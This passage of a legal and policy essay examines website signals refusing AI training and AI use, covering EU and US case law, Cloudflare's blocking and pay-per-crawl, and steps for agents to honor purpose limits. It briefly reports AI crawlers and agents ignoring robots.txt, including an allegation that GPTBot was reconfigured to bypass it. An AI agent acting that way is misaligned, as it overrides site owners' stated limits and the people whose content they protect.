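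The directive predates chatbots, and its text doesn't mention training generative models. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) reports that EU courts have so far consistently treated the use of works for AI training as text and data mining. The EU's highest court has yet to rule, but it now has its first case on generative AI, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General gives the court an advisory opinion, which the judges often follow but don't have to. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway but warned that some of his views were provisional.

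The opinion described in *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) favors developers. Under that opinion, the exception generally covers training, unless the developer took works from obviously illegal sources, got around technical protections or ignored a valid reservation.

### What software must be able to read

The fullest ruling on what makes a reservation valid concerns a photograph that Robert Kneschke had offered through a stock photo agency. The agency's terms prohibited the use of "automated programs" to download content. LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles open datasets for AI training, downloaded the photograph in 2021 and used software to check whether its caption matched. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the agency's clause was in ordinary prose. Kneschke argued that it was a valid opt-out.

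The Hamburg district court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION in 2024 under the research exception, which made the opt-out irrelevant. The judges still suggested that a ban in plain language could count as machine-readable. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, they also thought the clause did not have to mention text and data mining explicitly.

On December 10, 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). LAION could rely on the research exception, which Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes as broad and unrestricted. The judges also decided that LAION would have won under the general exception, because the agency's clause was not machine-readable. They required that software be able to interpret the text well enough to leave out the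 reserved content automatically, not just capture it. The clause didn't name text and data mining, so a program would first have had to work out whether the ban covered it.

The judges applied this test to the technology of 2021, before language models that could interpret such clauses were widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on the same facts in 2025. Szpunar's opinion supports that doubt. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to opt out, and thinks terms of service might be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them.

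On this approach, a sentence in a site's terms can gain legal force even if its wording stays the same, because the software that reads it has improved. The word "reliably" will matter, though, because in the tests by Imperial and colleagues, even Claude and Gemini often scraped prohibited sites when they had to find the rules themselves. LAION told the appeal court that software must be able to locate a restriction, understand it and classify it correctly without risk of error. Few human lawyers would meet that standard, and if a court adopted it, site owners could rely on little except fixed labels.

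Other European courts have disagreed about whether a reservation written in prose is enough. In 2024, an Amsterdam court required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted that a ban in a publicly accessible policy page could be enough. Rights holders continue to write their refusals for people. The claimant in a Munich music case, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), had put its reservation in the imprint, or legal notice, of its own website. A crawler that found the same lyrics on another site would have no reason to check that notice.

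Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the LAION case for September 3, 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). It is due to rule on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The court could decide the case on the research exception alone, without deciding what form a reservation must take.

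### A code of practice and a list of formats

Kneschke had to sue over his own picture, but the EU's AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can enforce. Under Article 53(1)(c), a company that provides a general-purpose AI model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recital 106 of the Act applies this duty to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. A recital explains a law but isn't binding by itself, so a company that trains in the United States could contest that reading.

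The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. They also promise to honor other machine-readable formats that standards bodies have adopted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both remain subject to the Act.

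Under the IETF's standard, robots.txt is only a request, but a signatory to the code breaks a commitment to a regulator if its training crawler ignores the file. The code also encourages, but doesn't require, signatories that run search engines to make sure that a site's refusal of data mining doesn't harm its place in search results.

The code doesn't settle which of the newer formats count, so the Commission asked for views between December 1, 2025, and January 23, 2026. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* describes the aim as identifying formats that are technically practical and already widely used. According to Open Future (2026), the Commission planned to combine the replies with a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office and compile a first list of formats. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols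 for reserving rights* adds that the Commission would review the list at least every two years.

A settled list has been slow to appear. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary of the consultation's results, says the Commission still wants to draw up the list. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thought in November 2026 that uniform standards were desirable and on their way.

Wide use is a hard condition for a new format to meet. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, found that 38.1% of about 500 publishers disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt, but only nine sites had a file for the TDM Reservation Protocol. The format that best fits Article 4 is therefore rarely used, and robots.txt, the most widely used, can't express a general reservation of text and data mining. AIPREF's labels could close that gap, since the code also covers future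 IETF versions of robots.txt.

### AI-written answers under EU law

The forum's "ai-use=n" has much weaker support in EU law than its "train-ai=n". Part of Like Company's complaint is that Gemini fetches news articles and uses them to answer questions. Advocate General Szpunar advised that this can infringe press publishers' rights "in certain circumstances" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026, translated from Spanish).

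Cornelißen describes two such circumstances. In one, the chatbot gains access unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a technical block on scraping. In the other, the answer copies so much of an article's recognizable wording that nobody needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article. The company behind the chatbot is responsible for an infringement if such use is part of its business model, or if it didn't take the precautions a careful operator would.

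Under this reasoning, an assistant that reports in its own words that several patients lost hair has probably infringed nothing. The forum can't use the press publishers' right either, because the directive limits that right to publications consisting mainly of journalism. The assistant does make technical copies of the thread while preparing its answer, and these might infringe the patients' copyright in some circumstances. It is also unclear whether a line in robots.txt counts as a block on scraping. If the court decides it does, "ai-use=n" would have far more legal force than it has now.

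### A sign on the lawn

American publishers have tried to make robots.txt legally enforceable. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI for copying articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot. One of its claims relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

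On December 15, 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He reasoned that robots.txt no more controls access to a website than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, since a crawler can disregard the file without a password or key. He also found that circumvention requires an act such as decrypting a work or breaking into a system, so disregarding an instruction does not qualify.

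Ziff Davis asked to amend its complaint to allege that reputable companies' bots obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein refused three days after the first ruling. Even if this were all true, he wrote, the file would stop a bot only if the bot's maker had chosen to follow it. He called the file's requests "precatory", a legal term meaning that they express a wish.

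A court in Pennsylvania reached a different conclusion in 2007. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which displays old copies of websites, enforced robots.txt itself, so the file stopped people from viewing archived pages. The court treated the file as a technological measure but warned against applying that finding to every robots.txt file. Whether robots.txt blocks access therefore depends on the software that reads it. An owner who wants the protection of section 1201 is better off having the server block crawlers. Reddit is testing a related argument against SerpApi, which it accuses of evading Google's defenses to collect Reddit posts from search results. In July 2026, a federal judge largely declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

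Stein's rulings don't make OpenAI's copying lawful. Ziff Davis's main claims of copyright infringement were not part of the motion, and they will probably depend on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that scrapers will also cite the rulings beyond section 1201, in trespass and hacking cases, as a reason to treat robots.txt as legally irrelevant.

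### Promises in the terms of service

A site owner can also argue that a visitor agreed to the site's rules. Although Amazon lost under the hacking statutes, companies are likely to rely more on their terms of service, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026).

The leading test for AI companies is Reddit's suit against Anthropic. Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, so Reddit can't easily sue for copyright infringement. It sued instead for breach of its user agreement, and added claims of unjust enrichment, trespass, interference with its contracts and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were in substance copyright claims. Federal copyright law displaces, or preempts, state-law claims that protect equivalent rights.

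In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson rejected that argument and sent all five claims back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that Thompson found that the user agreement binds both companies and imposes duties that differ from those under copyright law. The ruling cites 100,000 alleged visits by Anthropic's bots, according to Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026). Thompson was deciding which court should hear the dispute, so the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic broke the agreement.

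The argument about preemption continues. In June, Anthropic told the state court that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those under the Copyright Act, as quoted in MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). The two sides argued the question for nearly two hours at an August 12 hearing, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Federal judges have disagreed about whether claims of unjust enrichment are preempted. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim as preempted, while Thompson let Reddit's go forward.

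If Reddit wins, site owners will be able to give robots.txt some legal force by mentioning it in a contract. Reddit has done this in versions of its agreement that permit crawling only within the limits of its robots.txt file. The patient forum could do the same with its AIPREF line.

But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a crawler that never creates an account never clicks to accept a site's terms. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. However, an appeals court in New York decided in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) that a company whose software queried a database every day had accepted the terms attached to each reply, because it knew the terms and kept sending queries. An operator that has received a complaint from a site, or has logged its agents reading the terms,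 would find it hard to claim it didn't know them, which gives operators a perverse reason to build agents that don't read the terms.

### When an agent accepts the terms

Suppose the forum's threads sit behind a page that asks visitors to agree not to use AI to summarize them. A browser agent clicks "I agree", opens a thread and summarizes it. The agent's user may now have broken a contract they never saw.

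Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 14, electronic agents, meaning automated programs, can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. This removes the objection that no human took part, but ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and the agent's act must be attributable to the person behind it, a condition the federal E-Sign Act also includes. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) takes section 14 to mean that such contracts bind that person, which is a little too strong.

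When a user sends an agent to buy a kettle and the shop's terms cover the sale, it is easy to attribute the agent's acceptance of those terms to the user. It is harder when the user asked only what patients say about a medicine and the agent accepted a site's terms to find out. The agent's maker designed it to click through such terms, and the user may not know that it does. A court could hold the user to the agreement, hold the operator to it, or find that nobody accepted. If courts extended the Ninth Circuit's view of the Assistant as the user's tool to contracts, that view would favor holding the user to the agreement.

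A person who clicks "I agree" usually hasn't read the terms either. Kadaboina built a system that recorded these clicks for a consumer technology company, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen. An agent can read the whole document in that time and warn its user before anyone agrees.

### Three privacy signals

Machine-readable preferences have a longer history in privacy, where three signals met with very different fates.

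The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002, gave websites a machine-readable way to state why they collected data. A site described its data practices in a file, choosing from twelve fixed purposes such as telemarketing or site administration, and the visitor's browser compared the file with the visitor's preferences. Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected certain cookies unless the site sent an acceptable policy in a short code, so sites had a reason to send one even if it was false. In 2010, Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in about a third of the more than 33,000 coded policies they examined. Google's policy was a sentence that said it was not a P3P policy. Internet Explorer ignored words it didn't recognize, so it accepted Google's cookies.

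Do Not Track was a browser signal that asked websites not to track the user, and companies could decide whether to comply. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy groups spent years failing to agree on what compliance required. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer reflected users' choices. California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but not to obey it. The group writing the standard closed in 2019. In 2023, a Berlin court ruled that LinkedIn had misled users by announcing that it ignored Do Not Track, because the signal could be a valid objection under EU data protection law, which already gave people a right to object.

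Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, was built on such rights. Users send the signal to tell a business not to sell or share their personal data, and California's regulations require businesses to treat it as a legal opt-out. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations, including that it had ignored the signal. Colorado and Connecticut also require businesses to honor it. Colorado's attorney general had to publish a list of recognized signals, which at first contained only Global Privacy Control. The European Commission has set out to publish a similar list.

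For site owners, the most useful lesson is that legal force came from a right that existed apart from the signal. P3P failed despite its precise vocabulary. Because of Article 4(3), a European refusal of training is somewhat like Global Privacy Control, while the same refusal in the United States is closer to Do Not Track. Under Colorado's rules, a signal that is on by default doesn't count if it comes from preinstalled software, but it does count if it comes from a browser that a person chose because it advertises privacy protection. By that standard, owners who signed up for Cloudflare's service to keep AI crawlers out have made a choice, even if they never saw the exact line that expresses it.

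The comparison with Global Privacy Control fails in three ways. A person who uses it is making a choice about their own data, whereas the forum's operators are making one about other people's posts. A regulator can also visit a shop's website with the signal switched on and check whether the page still sends data to advertisers, but nobody outside an AI company can watch it train a model. Finally, opting out of a data sale does little harm to anyone except the companies involved, while a site that refuses AI answers may frustrate a reader with a good reason to ask. A legislature that made "ai-use=n" binding would have to decide how much that reader's interest counts.

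### What remains for the agent to judge

Where a legal duty applies, it settles some of the disagreements between the three views. A company that trains a commercial model for the EU market cannot ignore a valid reservation, even if its users would benefit or it believes the patients wouldn't mind. It also can't easily comply only in Europe, since the same model usually serves every market.

The duty falls on the operator, which has lawyers and time. A crawler that finds "train-ai=n" on the forum can't determine who owns the posts, whether the research exception applies or which country's courts would hear the case. The operator should settle those questions beforehand and give the crawler a simple rule, such as leaving out every page with a refusal unless a person has confirmed a license or an exception. Some refusals will turn out to have no legal force, so the operator will lose some text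 it was entitled to use, but that mistake is easier to undo than using text it had no right to use.

The law also restricts some uses that a website's signals don't prohibit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health information special protection, so a developer that copies patients' stories from a forum needs a lawful basis for processing them even if the forum publishes "train-ai=y".

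The law settles much less for the assistant and the browser agent. Summarizing a public thread in new words is probably lawful in Europe, and in the United States it may depend on whether anyone accepted the forum's terms. In most such cases the agent is legally free to read the thread, so whether it should honor the forum's refusal depends on the arguments about consent, the user's freedom and the patients' expectations. But if a page asks for agreement to its terms, an agent should not click through on its own judgment, because the agreement might bind the user.

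## What honoring, ignoring or enforcing signals does to the web

Where the law lets operators choose, the effects on the web are a large part of the argument. AI companies that honor signals lose access to some material, possibly the most reliable. If they ignore signals, site owners may switch from signals to blocking automated visitors, including ones most people would want to let in.

### What leaves when companies honor refusals

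Site owners began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 websites that were sources for widely used training datasets. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary of the audit, restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, and sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'.

The share of sites that refuse AI depends on what counts as refusing. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, Andrews's report for Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, covers 11,100 of the world's most popular sites. Only 12.7% of them refused an AI crawler by name. The other 27.2% counted in the title's "four in 10" refused all bots with an asterisk rule, and some of those rules may predate AI crawlers by years. Newspapers refused AI crawlers by name more often, at 64%.

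Honoring refusals can lower the quality of the sources AI systems draw on, as well as the quantity, because reputable news sites refuse AI visitors more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) searched for 63 AI-related names in the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources for accuracy. Among sites that had a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI visitor from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The average reputable site named 15.5 AI visitors, and the average misinformation site named fewer than one.

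Archived copies of the files show that the gap grew. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites and 4.6% of the misinformation sites had such a ban. By May 2025, the shares had risen to nearly 60% and 9.2%.

Some sites also refuse crawlers at the server, whatever their robots.txt allows. When the researchers requested each home page under the name ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. A crawler that used that name and ignored robots.txt would therefore have found the two groups about equally open. One that obeyed robots.txt would also have skipped many more reputable sites than misinformation sites, because by May 2025 42% of the reputable sites disallowed ClaudeBot there, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites.

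Blocking could affect answers as well as training, since 45% of the reputable sites also refused ChatGPT-User. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether an alarming story about a vaccine is true. An assistant under a similar ban would be unable to open nearly half of the reputable news sites but could open almost every site that spreads such stories.

Answers could plausibly get worse this way, but Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined neither training data nor AI answers. A company doesn't have to use a conspiracy site just because the site allows it, and it can buy licenses from newspapers. Honoring refusals makes good sources scarcer or more expensive, but the effect on answers depends on what companies use instead. Researchers could test this by asking one assistant about known false claims twice, once with robots.txt compliance switched on and once with it off. In 2025, NewsGuard,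 which rates news sites, tested 11 leading models on known false claims and found false information in 28% of the responses, but that figure alone doesn't show whether robots.txt played a role.

### Owners who refuse training but want to be found

AI search would lose less than AI training, because many site owners treat the two differently. In Zyte's data, sites refuse the training crawler GPTBot five times as often as they explicitly allow it, and they refuse Bytespider, another training crawler, 17 times as often. They refuse the search crawler OAI-SearchBot twice as often as they explicitly allow it. Ten percent of newspaper sites explicitly allow at least one AI crawler, although newspapers refuse them more than any other industry does.

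The startup study by Mehri and colleagues is a cleaner test because it compares how the same site treats training and search crawlers. Their random sample covered business software and financial technology companies backed by the investor Y Combinator. Eighteen of the 569 sites blocked a training crawler on at least one of six common pages, such as the home page or the pricing page. Fifteen of those 18 still allowed the main AI search crawlers, and no site blocked search crawlers while allowing training crawlers.

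Eighteen sites are a small basis for a general claim. Mehri and colleagues also run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. It may be more surprising that 102 sites named an AI crawler in robots.txt. Most of those sites blocked no AI crawlers on the pages tested, so they had named them for some other reason, perhaps to welcome them.

A site that refuses AI crawlers can also lose traffic. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) describes research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The same research also reports a loss of 23.1% of monthly visits. The two figures are far apart, and if either includes bot visits, part of the loss is just the blocked crawlers no longer visiting.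 But if the loss is mostly human readers, publishers that refuse AI crawlers lose some of the readers they were trying to protect.

### From asking to blocking

When a company ignores robots.txt, a site's owner can write a stricter file, block the company's crawler or do nothing. In June 2024, reports spread that PerplexityBot was disobeying robots.txt. The following month, 26 of the news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked replaced a partial ban on the crawler with a full one. The new bans were still in robots.txt, which the crawler had reportedly ignored, so they are better evidence of owners' anger than of a move to stronger defenses.

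Shopping and travel sites commonly block bots, though nobody has shown that ignored signals caused this. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with a simple program and an automated browser. Both identified themselves, as publishers ask agents to do, by giving their names and linking to the people running them. Even so, neither could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). The share was 43% among the 35 travel sites and 8% among sports and venue sites. Merchants have other reasons to block bots, such as fraud and competitors copying their prices.

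Heavy crawling gives site owners another reason to restrict access, even when crawlers obey every rule. According to Cloudflare data cited by PPC Land, AI operators crawl between 118 and nearly 50,000 pages for each reader they send back.

### How network-level blocking works

If the patient forum uses a company such as Cloudflare, a request for a thread goes to Cloudflare's servers before it reaches the forum's. Cloudflare uses the visitor's stated name, network address and behavior to try to match it to a known bot. It then applies the forum's settings and either passes the request on or returns an error. Unlike a line in robots.txt, the error stops the visitor from getting the page. DataDome also sells bot protection, and TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots.

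In July 2026, Cloudflare began sorting AI visitors by purpose. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* describes three categories. Search covers bots that build a database to answer questions later, Training covers crawlers that collect material for models, and Agent covers software acting for a person, such as ChatGPT-User or a browser agent. A site owner could admit each category, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with ads.

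Lee and Becker also announced that from September 15, new sites on the network would block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads unless the owner chose otherwise. They reasoned that an ad is a sign the owner wanted a person to see the page. This default treats the assistant and the browser agent much like a training crawler, although a person is waiting for the answer.

Cloudflare changed its plans in August. According to PPC Land, under the new policy, new customers who report earning money from ads start with a setting that refuses training, and other new customers start with no restrictions. Accounts conflict about what happened to the default against agents. PPC Land's timeline still lists it as starting on September 15, while de Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe such a default as already in force on one large network. In November, Cloudflare announced further controls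 for personal agents in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026).

Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot are harder to handle because each collects pages for both search and training. In July, Cloudflare had planned to block them wherever an owner blocked training, which would have removed those sites from the main search engines. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the choices that owners received in September instead:

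| Training setting | Crawlers that only collect training data | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | May enter | May enter |
| Disallow AI Training | Cannot enter | May enter for search, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Cannot open those pages | Cannot open those pages |
| Block | Cannot enter | Cannot enter, so the site gives up search |

For the three search companies, the second setting still relies on a request. Cloudflare lets the crawler take the page, and the owner has to trust the company not to train on it. Microsoft doesn't plan to honor the new robots.txt rule until early 2027. Network-level blocking can stop a crawler from fetching a page, but when one fetch serves two purposes, it can't allow one use and prevent the other.

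### Signed identities

Scrapers can give false names, so a site can't safely admit a bot based on its name alone. Web Bot Auth, a standard Cloudflare proposed, lets a bot prove who runs it.

sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare* (2025) explains the setup. The bot's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The bot uses the secret key to sign each request. According to Godberry Studios, the request carries three extra headers, called Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature. Together they tell the receiving server whose key to use, which parts of the request the signature covers and what the signature is. The server checks it against the public key. A scraper can copy the name GPTBot, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature without the secret key.

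The signature proves who sent a request but not why. OpenAI could sign a request from its search crawler and later train on the page, and the signature would still be valid. A signature is also less informative when one company runs bots for many others. Lee and Becker describe a site owner who trusts the payment company Stripe but not everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a weekend project. They propose adding a second label to such requests, naming the party behind them and stating how that party will use the content. Cloudflare returned to the problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which points out that websites often see only the intermediary and not the person an agent works for.

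### Payment per crawl

A site that can identify a crawler can also charge it. Cloudflare began testing payment per crawl in July 2025, using the web's error code 402, which had long been little used. An owner sets one price per request for the whole site and can let chosen crawlers in free or block them.

Suppose the patient forum charges one cent. A crawler requests a thread and offers up to two cents in a header called "crawler-max-price". Cloudflare charges the forum's price of one cent and returns the page. If the crawler offers half a cent, or nothing, it receives a 402 error with the price and can try again. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the forum. Crawlers sign these requests with Web Bot Auth, and since December 2025 the signature has also had to cover the price, which closed a way to avoid paying.

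A year later Cloudflare moved away from this model because a company can crawl an article once and use it a thousand times, according to TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026). Publishers are now to be paid according to how often AI products use their work. This measure is closer to what publishers object to, but uses have to be counted inside an AI company's systems, whereas a site can count crawls in its own log.

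### The case for enforcement

Supporters of enforcement think requests have been tested fairly and are not enough. Robots.txt worked for search engines because they and site owners wanted the same thing. AI companies, however, gain from pages whose owners refuse them, and their crawlers and fetchers vary widely in measured compliance. Relying on goodwill also puts compliant companies at a disadvantage, since an operator that obeys a newspaper's refusal competes with one that doesn't. Blocking removes that disadvantage if it works. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told Cloudflare that AI companies will have a reason to seek permission once they can no longer take content for free.

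Owners can then use a contract to set a price, forbid training, require records and specify a penalty. A known company that breaks the contract is easier to sue than an anonymous visitor that ignored a text file.

A site, or the network in front of it, can use access to bargain over how its content is used, which is the best answer to the complaint that blocking can't control use. Cloudflare's network covers more than 20% of web domains, so it can demand terms from Google that a small forum could not. Lee and Becker write that a bot caught abusing its permissions will lose its "Verified" status, and with it the right to enter sites on that network. In August, Cloudflare set four conditions that crawlers serving both search and training must meet to keep visiting sites that refuse training. According to PPC Land, the crawler's operator must honor the refusal, let sites opt out of AI summaries,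 show owners which of their pages it made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's place in search.

Some of these conditions are still only promises. When Cloudflare announced them, no major operator offered the page-by-page report on training. Microsoft's crawler kept its access in September although its support for the new rule was months away. A company that hides its agents inside ordinary browsers has no status to lose. Enforcement works best against operators that identify themselves, and many of those would have followed a clear request anyway.

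### Who bears the cost

Marro and colleagues argue that accounts, access keys and firewalls take more engineering and upkeep than most small sites can manage. Cloudflare includes its AI controls in its free plan, which weakens this objection. But the patient forum would then depend on one company to recognize its visitors and interpret its wishes, and it would have little say if the company changed the settings.

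Researchers, archives and disabled people may lose more. A block on agents affects both a shopper who wants to avoid ads and a blind user whose browser agent reads pages aloud. Marro and colleagues warn that developers of accessibility tools who can't meet each site's requirements turn to workarounds, which make the tools less reliable. The claim that these groups lose more rests mostly on argument, because access studies count closed sites and not the people who needed them. But the misinformation study is an example of what scholarship could lose, since it could trace the growth of refusals only because the Internet Archive had been able to keep old copies of the robots.txt files.

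Signed identities could help known libraries and universities, which can publish a key and ask for an exception. They do less for a student running a small research crawler or a reader who wants to remain anonymous. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable", and say that small sources of traffic need privacy.

All of this gives more power to the companies that sit between websites and bots. Cloudflare decides which bots count as search, which operators are trustworthy and what new customers' sites refuse by default. Between July and September 2026, it twice changed its policy on search crawlers that also collect training data, and each version would have let Google crawl a different part of the web. Cloudflare also now writes robots.txt files from its customers' settings. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt,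 And It Has A Point*, objects that three settings don't let owners set a separate policy for each crawler. Owners can turn the feature off and write the file themselves, but it is on by default for new customers.

The feature makes sense because a site's robots.txt may disallow a crawler that its firewall lets through, and Cloudflare says some crawlers use the contradiction as an excuse to ignore the restriction. But it also means that one company writes the request, enforces it and handles any payment.

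A regulator can apply similar pressure with more accountability. On June 3, 2026, the United Kingdom's competition authority imposed its first binding conduct requirement on how Google treats publishers. A control that lets sites opt out of Google's AI Overviews became available the same day, and the main obligations were due to take legal force on December 3. The control applies to whole sites, and page-level choices are due in March 2027.

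### Whether honoring signals keeps sites open

If the coordination argument is right, owners will admit agents that follow their rules and concentrate on blocking the rest. But ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it, and about a quarter of the news sites in the misinformation study still blocked it at the server. Those owners may not have known that it complied, or they may have objected to AI training whether or not the crawler complied.

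An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of site owners and give them a record of which crawlers had obeyed their robots.txt files. If those owners then unblocked the obedient crawlers more often than the other half did, compliance would be helping crawlers regain access. If both halves kept the same blocks, owners would be objecting to what AI companies do with their pages, and obeying robots.txt would not get crawlers unblocked.

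OpenAI and Anthropic have also created something close to a natural experiment. In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, and in February 2026 Anthropic committed all three of its crawlers and fetchers to following the file. If site owners block agents because of broken trust, server-level blocks on ChatGPT-User should since have grown faster than those on Claude-User at similar sites. Researchers would have to allow for ChatGPT's larger share of traffic, which gives owners another reason to block it.

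Another test could come from the shared entry for refusing AI training that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to support by 2027. Site owners who now block whole crawlers could use that entry instead and let the crawlers back in for search. If blocking fell among sites that adopted the entry, without a similar fall elsewhere, that would be good evidence that a refusal companies honor can keep a site open. Researchers should also check whether the same sites admit an archive's crawler, a university's crawler and a screen-reading agent, because owners might reopen their sites only to the four large companies.

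## How an agent could check and keep to a permitted purpose

Site owners have little reason to readmit agents that cannot reliably keep to a stated purpose, and few operators have explained how their agents would do so. Kadaboina cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agents in which only six had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, and 16 had no clear statement about it.

A purpose limit is harder to follow than a path rule. A program can obey "Disallow: /members/" just by comparing two strings of text, but obeying "train-ai=n" requires information about what its operator will later do with the page.

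### Seven steps

An agent could handle each page this way:

1. List every purpose the page will serve. The user's task is one. The operator may add others, such as keeping a copy to trace software errors, saving notes in the assistant's memory, answering other users from a cache, or training a model.
2. Collect the site's signals from robots.txt, the HTTP headers and the page's own file, along with any terms of service that apply.
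3. Match each purpose to a usage category, such as AI Training or AI Use.
4. Resolve conflicts separately for each purpose. Under AIPREF, a refusal prevails over a permission.
5. Decide what to do about purposes on which the site has stated no preference.
6. For each purpose the site has refused, check whether there is a strong enough reason to go ahead anyway, such as accessibility.
7. Drop the purposes that failed and go ahead with the rest. If the user's own task failed, ask the user, take a route the site permits, or decline and explain why.

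The first step is the easiest to skip. A language model's context includes the user's request, but it usually doesn't show whether the operator will train on the conversation. The operator therefore has to add its own uses to the list, and update them whenever another team finds a new use for stored pages.

Ordinary code can do most of the next three steps, and it should, because the models that Imperial, Slate and Kolt tested rarely took a site's rules into account unless someone gave them the text. The tool that fetches pages could read the signals first and give the model the result along with the page.

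Conflicts between formats need more judgment, since AIPREF's rule covers only statements in its own vocabulary. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who is registered with a clinic in one country and wants a vaccination in another, so software may have to combine several eligibility policies and resolve their inconsistencies. An agent faces a smaller version of this problem when a website's robots.txt allows access but its terms forbid AI summaries. Following the prohibition is the cautious choice, because an owner is more likely to have left robots.txt unchanged than to have written a prohibition by accident.

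In the last step, asking the user is a safeguard that quickly weakens if the agent does it often. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. They propose fixed rules for common cases and questions only for rare or sensitive ones. When an agent declines, it should give the site's refusal as the reason. If it pretends that the page failed to load, the user won't know to object, look elsewhere or open the page themselves.

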